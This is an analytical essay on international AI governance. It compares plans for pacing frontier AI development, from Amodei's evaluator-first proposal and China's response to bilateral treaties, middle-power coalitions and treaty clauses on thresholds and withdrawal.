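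In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposes a three-step plan. First, each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with their governments' help where antitrust law is an obstacle. Third, the democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

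Amodei adds that the steps need not come strictly in order, and governments have already started on the last one with the US–China dialogue. But the evaluators come first because they are supposed to make promises about pace checkable, and without them both later steps would have little basis. With each step, the evaluators would have to convince parties that are harder to satisfy. An American evaluator based at Anthropic may reassure OpenAI, but Beijing would presumably want evidence from someone it had helped to choose.

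The Los Angeles Times reports that Amodei also ranked four possible deals with China and other adversaries from most to least feasible. The table gives his ranking and a rough assessment of each deal on the two points that mattered most in the models and the nuclear cases.

| Possible deal | What a cheat would gain | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Probably little | Very little |
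| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | A short head start in the market | Test results, if both trust the method |
| Speed limit on AI that builds its own successors | Possibly a large lead | Almost nothing from outside |
| Substantial limits on all frontier development, or a pause | The largest lead | Chips and data centres, in part |

Even the easiest deal could be broken. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban on biological weapons. Amodei argues that a speed limit that took a country from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would add a lot of safety, and that the country would lose little strategic advantage. He compares the limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles.

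The policy professional Aditya Sinha objects in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that satellites can count missiles but can't distinguish a data centre training its own successor from one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but China would have to admit them too. A deal that Amodei ranks third in difficulty therefore depends on a kind of access that no government has yet granted a rival.

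### How China heard it

Two days after the September essay, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that the state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at excluding China from AI governance, and argued that shutting the country out of AI innovation would make a loss of control more likely. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

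Within two weeks of the angry editorial, which was not a negotiating position, China had announced its AI dialogue with the United States. But Amodei had given his critics plenty to quote. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes his statement that "a key part of pacing" is to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". He suggests talking about what both sides stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did.

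The incentives are a bigger problem than the wording. Amodei wants the democracies to have a large lead so that they can slow down without falling behind. That is a coherent reason to want a lead, but it gives China no reason to slow down as well. In November, Amodei again proposed coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls stay in place whatever China does, China cannot get them lifted by signing an agreement.

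Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use American pressure differently. They think China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so they argue that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China, and to give up the throttling in exchange for a pacing deal that binds both countries. This resembles the safety-test case with A, B and C, where C joined because staying out had put it at a disadvantage. It has the same drawback, because a party that sees the threat coming can use the time to make itself less vulnerable, as China has been doing with chips for years.

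Sinha makes a related point using *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, the model of two states that choose between racing and pausing. Its four possible outcomes are that both states pause, both race, both would prefer to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Sinha thinks Amodei's plan assumes the last of these. In the model, he says, this outcome ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and cutting off its chips does not end it.

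China may not see a catastrophe as likely, at least soon. Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese AI companies are working on systems that improve themselves, but believe the point at which progress might escape human control is still far off. He attributes this view partly to their limited computing power. If he is right, export controls may unintentionally hinder negotiations. They give the democracies more time by keeping China further behind, but they also keep Chinese developers further from the experiences that frightened their American rivals.

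China shows signs of taking AI safety more seriously. Its monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI reported in The Korea Times. In the past year, though, only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any of their releases. Chan also finds that Beijing has begun to worry more about cyberattacks and AI systems escaping human control. These fears overlap with American ones and favour the lower half of Amodei's ladder.

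### The United States alone, to begin with

A plan that begins with democracies could begin with just one, the United States. Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios and policy plans for advanced AI, originally put an international deal before serious domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests that the opposite order may be better. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and may also steal algorithms and models. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy.

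ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States now and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies so closely. Limits on American computing power, or on the use of AI to automate research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies only delayed releasing their models for another six months of testing, the gap might hardly change, because Chinese companies would also have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from. Such a delay would not be pacing, since the models inside the laboratories would keep improving. The article concludes that the United States could regulate AI without necessarily needing a deal with China.

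In the ten-developer example, the first group had to be larger because outsiders sped up. Here the main outsider slows down at least somewhat when the leader does, so a first group of one might be enough.

Whether the American lead is long enough depends on how much time safety work needs. A leader can delay its work by as much as its lead before rivals catch up, however much it slows down. Suppose American developers have a seven-month lead and work at half speed while their Chinese rivals carry on as before. The Americans lose a month of lead every two months, so the lead lasts fourteen months, seven more than the same work would take at full speed. At a quarter of full speed, the lead lasts a little over nine months, but the delay is again seven. On ChinaTalk's higher figure for the lead, the delay might approach fourteen months.

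Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, so in his view a domestic slowdown might be almost enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, believes many years are necessary, so in his view a domestic slowdown can only be a first step. They disagree about China's place in the sequence mostly because they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, which no theory of negotiation will settle.

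Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American developers would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Laboratory experiments on such gestures have had mixed results, and much depends on whether the other side is tempted to take advantage or only distrustful. A pause could win over Chinese leaders who feared AI but were afraid to stop alone, though leaders who thought the danger remote, as Chan describes, would be more likely to see a chance to get ahead.

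### The United States and China first

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, begins where Amodei's plan ends. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs above a hundredth of that limit. The limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about four times as many operations to train.

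The two countries would be the initial members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could later admit others with great power or particular leverage over AI development, and as many countries as possible would join the coalition itself. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that its members can change the rules quickly, because they would have to lower the limit on training compute repeatedly as algorithms improve. If developers learned to do the same work with half the computing power each year, a model trained at the limit after three years would be as capable as one trained with eight times as much computing power at the start.

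Under the plan, other states are expected to join because of the founders' influence and because membership would bring security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that still refused could face sanctions and, if necessary, action to disrupt the development of superintelligence. This part of the plan is fairly convincing because it has the structure of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and most of the latecomers would depend on one founder or the other for chips.

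Getting the two founders to sign is harder. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist and that the United States would be giving up its lead. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chan asks why China should agree to slow down if it sees no crisis coming. The form of the limit also matters, because of Goldstein and Salib's point about second place. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead. If both countries slow to half speed, China needs fourteen months to reach the point where the United States is today, and it never catches up. If both stop at the same ceiling, China arrives seven months after the United States and the two are then equal. The United States will prefer the slowdown and China the ceiling. The draft treaty uses a ceiling, which is a large and probably necessary concession to China.

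A government would also have to decide what it was agreeing to. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how anyone would enforce it, so its opponents attack things its supporters don't want and its supporters promise benefits that might never come. He still expects governments to try it soon, because either the speed of progress or a series of accidents will frighten them, and he worries that they will then adopt whatever flawed mechanism is available. A first group could usefully spend its early meetings on definitions, even if it could agree on nothing else.

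Others want the two countries to start with much less. Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, drafted the *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* with the help of OpenAI's Astra model, because he thinks AI should have a say in a dialogue about AI. Under the proposal, senior officials would meet every quarter, preferably in Switzerland, and working groups would continue between meetings. The talks would cover only dangers that neither country can handle alone, such as AI-assisted biological attacks, failures in nuclear command systems and financial instability. The two countries would later take norms that worked to other countries. Bishop doubts that the politics will allow it.

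Bishop's plan and the column in The Korea Times disagree about how closely to tie AI talks to the economic relationship. Bishop would put the officials who run that relationship in charge, because they have the influence to get things done. The column argues that the talks should be kept separate from the economic contest and that a package deal would be a mistake. It proposes that, for now, each government only learn what the other fears and what it is doing about those fears. The column is probably right about modest measures such as the incident channel, but for a real slowdown Washington would need trade and chips to bargain with.

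### Middle powers first

Countries other than the United States and China also object that every tool for slowing China down slows down anyone else who is behind, as Sinha points out on behalf of India. Two kinds of plan would let these countries begin talks without waiting for Washington or Beijing.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of countries it calls "bridge powers" build advanced AI together, pooling their money, talent and computing power so as not to depend on American or Chinese models. A joint project would give them a better alternative if talks failed, and the superpowers might listen more carefully to a group with a strong model of its own. Catching up would be expensive, since they would start with a tenth of the computing power of the world's largest machines. The more serious difficulty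 is that the project would add a frontier developer. If an agreement on pacing needs every such developer's signature, the bridge powers would gain influence by becoming one more party that has to sign, which would make the agreement harder to reach.

The other approach relies on pressure. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers first agree among themselves not to build superintelligence, then use trade restrictions to push the superpowers to join. Unlike the landmine campaigners, such a coalition might have something both superpowers want. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan produces most of those chips. A few well-chosen members would therefore matter more than a hundred others, as in the climate simulations.

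But the members with the most leverage are also among the most exposed to pressure. ASML's machines contain American parts, and Washington has already used this to influence where the company may sell. Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence. While the coalition was still forming, a superpower would offer the one or two essential members a better deal or threaten them, as C did when it tried to buy off B. The founders of the Basel accord avoided this because they controlled the markets they threatened to close. A middle-power coalition would have to finish its deal quickly and secure firm commitments from its key members before it announced any penalties.

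Britain's Manchester Compact is a gentler version, in which middle powers agree on principles and then try to persuade the others at the G20. It risks much less and threatens nobody. Judging by the historical cases, it therefore gives neither superpower much reason to accept more than it already planned to do. The draft may still be useful if Washington and Beijing later want an agreement and need a text quickly.

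### Everyone at once

The case for starting at the UN is partly about fairness. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to Amodei's coalition because the danger extends beyond its members. A pathogen designed with the help of a frontier model would threaten people whatever their government's alliances, and so would an AI system that nobody could control. The paper argues that risks with global consequences therefore need global governance.

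Nearly everyone would suffer from an AI catastrophe, but only a few developers and governments could cause or prevent one. An agreement among them could protect Kenya even if Kenya took no part in the negotiations. But Kenya would have no assurance that they had considered its interests. They might give up a safeguard in exchange for cheaper chips, or write rules that keep other countries permanently dependent. Aghion and colleagues found a similar danger in trade talks, where the leading country gained by bargaining with the others one at a time, at the expense of whichever came last.

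In *Moving Forward in the Climate Negotiations* (2012), the political theorist Robyn Eckersley rejects clubs that contain only powerful states, but accepts that nearly 200 states can't bargain effectively. She proposes a small council inside the UN process, with seats for the states most responsible for climate change, the most capable of solving it and the most vulnerable to it. The council would report to the full membership.

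In AI talks, the United States and China would fill most of the seats for countries responsible for the problem and countries able to address it. Vulnerability to AI is much harder to define than an island's vulnerability to rising seas. A poor country with weak cyber defences has a claim to be vulnerable, but so does a rich one whose economy depends on software. Even so, the two leaders would lose little by giving a few seats to other countries, as long as those countries could take part in discussions but not veto decisions.

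In the 2016 journal version of his work on climate clubs, Falkner takes the great powers' side more seriously. He argues that a regime can also lack legitimacy in the eyes of the states that have to do most of the work, and that a club that recognises their special position may make them readier to accept special duties. This fits Trump's preference for dealing with Xi alone rather well. A text that began in the UN would probably lose his support at the start. One that the two leaders took to the UN afterwards, as the nuclear superpowers did in 1968, might gain legitimacy with both the great powers and other states, although the experience of the non-nuclear states suggests that those joining later should get their side of the bargain in writing.

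### Clauses that join one stage to the next

Any order of talks needs terms for moving from one stage to the next. The simplest is a conditional commitment, and companies could make a version of it without a treaty. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a frontier developer stop training more capable models, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The developer would define the pause to suit its own teams and refine the definition with others later.

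A pause that lapses is far less risky for a company than a promise to stop permanently. Suppose the company loses 1 unit of value for each month it pauses and would gain 10 from a lasting joint pause. A two-month trial is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a joint pause by more than 20 percentage points. The threat to resume is also credible, because a company that finds itself pausing alone will want to resume.

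The usual alternative is a promise to pause only if others do, which the blogger Scott Alexander, to whom Irving was replying, had treated as the simpler request. Irving disagrees, because a company that makes such a promise has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have met the condition, and companies don't usually make big decisions on such evidence. For example, if Google announced a slowdown but kept hiring researchers, it would be unclear whether OpenAI had to pause. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as meeting the condition. A conditional promise between competitors also carries antitrust risks that a unilateral pause does not.

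Treaties can use a participation threshold for the same purpose. A threshold based on the UN panel's figures for computing power (75% American, 15% Chinese) could make either country essential without naming it.

| Share of computing power needed before the treaty takes effect | Who could keep it from taking effect by staying out |
|---|---|
| Up to 25% | Nobody alone |
| More than 25%, up to 85% | The United States |
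| More than 85%, up to 90% | The United States or China |

The Montreal Protocol's two-thirds threshold would therefore let the democracies start without China, while a threshold of 86% would make them wait for it. A treaty on common testing standards could use the lower threshold, since tests are useful even if China stays out. A pacing agreement probably needs the higher one if Lifland is right about how long pacing must last. The shares change whenever a large data centre opens, so the drafters would have to fix a reference year, as the Montreal negotiators did.

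Amodei's accession terms are formally open to China but exclude it in practice. Haydn Belfield proposes terms based on a country's conduct rather than its political system, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (2025). Countries would first regulate their own frontier developers. An international agency would then certify that their rules were adequate, and under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certificate could not import advanced chips. An autocracy could qualify if it policed its developers properly.

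Each stage is useful on its own and makes the next easier to build. American rules on testing, for example, are worth having even if no agency ever certifies them. The recurring weakness is that the penalty hurts importers most and China least. Beijing might also see Belfield's fourth institution, a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models, as the democratic coalition under another name.

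Offering new members a share in later rule-making takes nothing from the founders at first, and it addresses China's complaint about who writes the rules. It can also undo the agreement, as in the earlier example of five states sharing one standard. Scher and colleagues' council would face the same problem if it gave every new member a veto, because it could then no longer tighten its limits as algorithms improved. The founders could let a majority tighten a limit and require near-unanimity to loosen it. A powerful latecomer may refuse these terms, and the founders would then have to choose between keeping their rule and getting its signature.

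Exit terms affect whether anyone is willing to go first. Finke considers an agreement to cap computing power for training that China and the NATO countries have signed but some weaker states have not. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap, and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Negotiators would then not have to agree at the outset on what would make AI safe, which none of them knows. However, developers could use the period to prepare for rapid development as soon as it ends.

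He suggests four months' notice because the fastest data centre project so far took about that long. If an outsider obtained enough chips to match the members' cap and started construction, a member that gave notice the same day would be free to act just as the outsider's machines came on. If the notice period were a year, the outsider could train without restraint for another eight months.

The same four-month notice period also has to protect members from one another, and it looks short for that purpose. A country that leaves already has its data centres and can start a larger training run as soon as the notice expires. If China is seven months behind, four months' warning that the United States is leaving won't give it time to catch up. Longer notice would reassure the weaker founder, but it would keep both founders bound by the agreement if an outsider pulled ahead. Finke notes that his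 figure assumes members can't reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If they could track chips well enough to see a build-up coming a year in advance, they could accept a much longer notice period, and the weaker founder would have less to fear from signing early.
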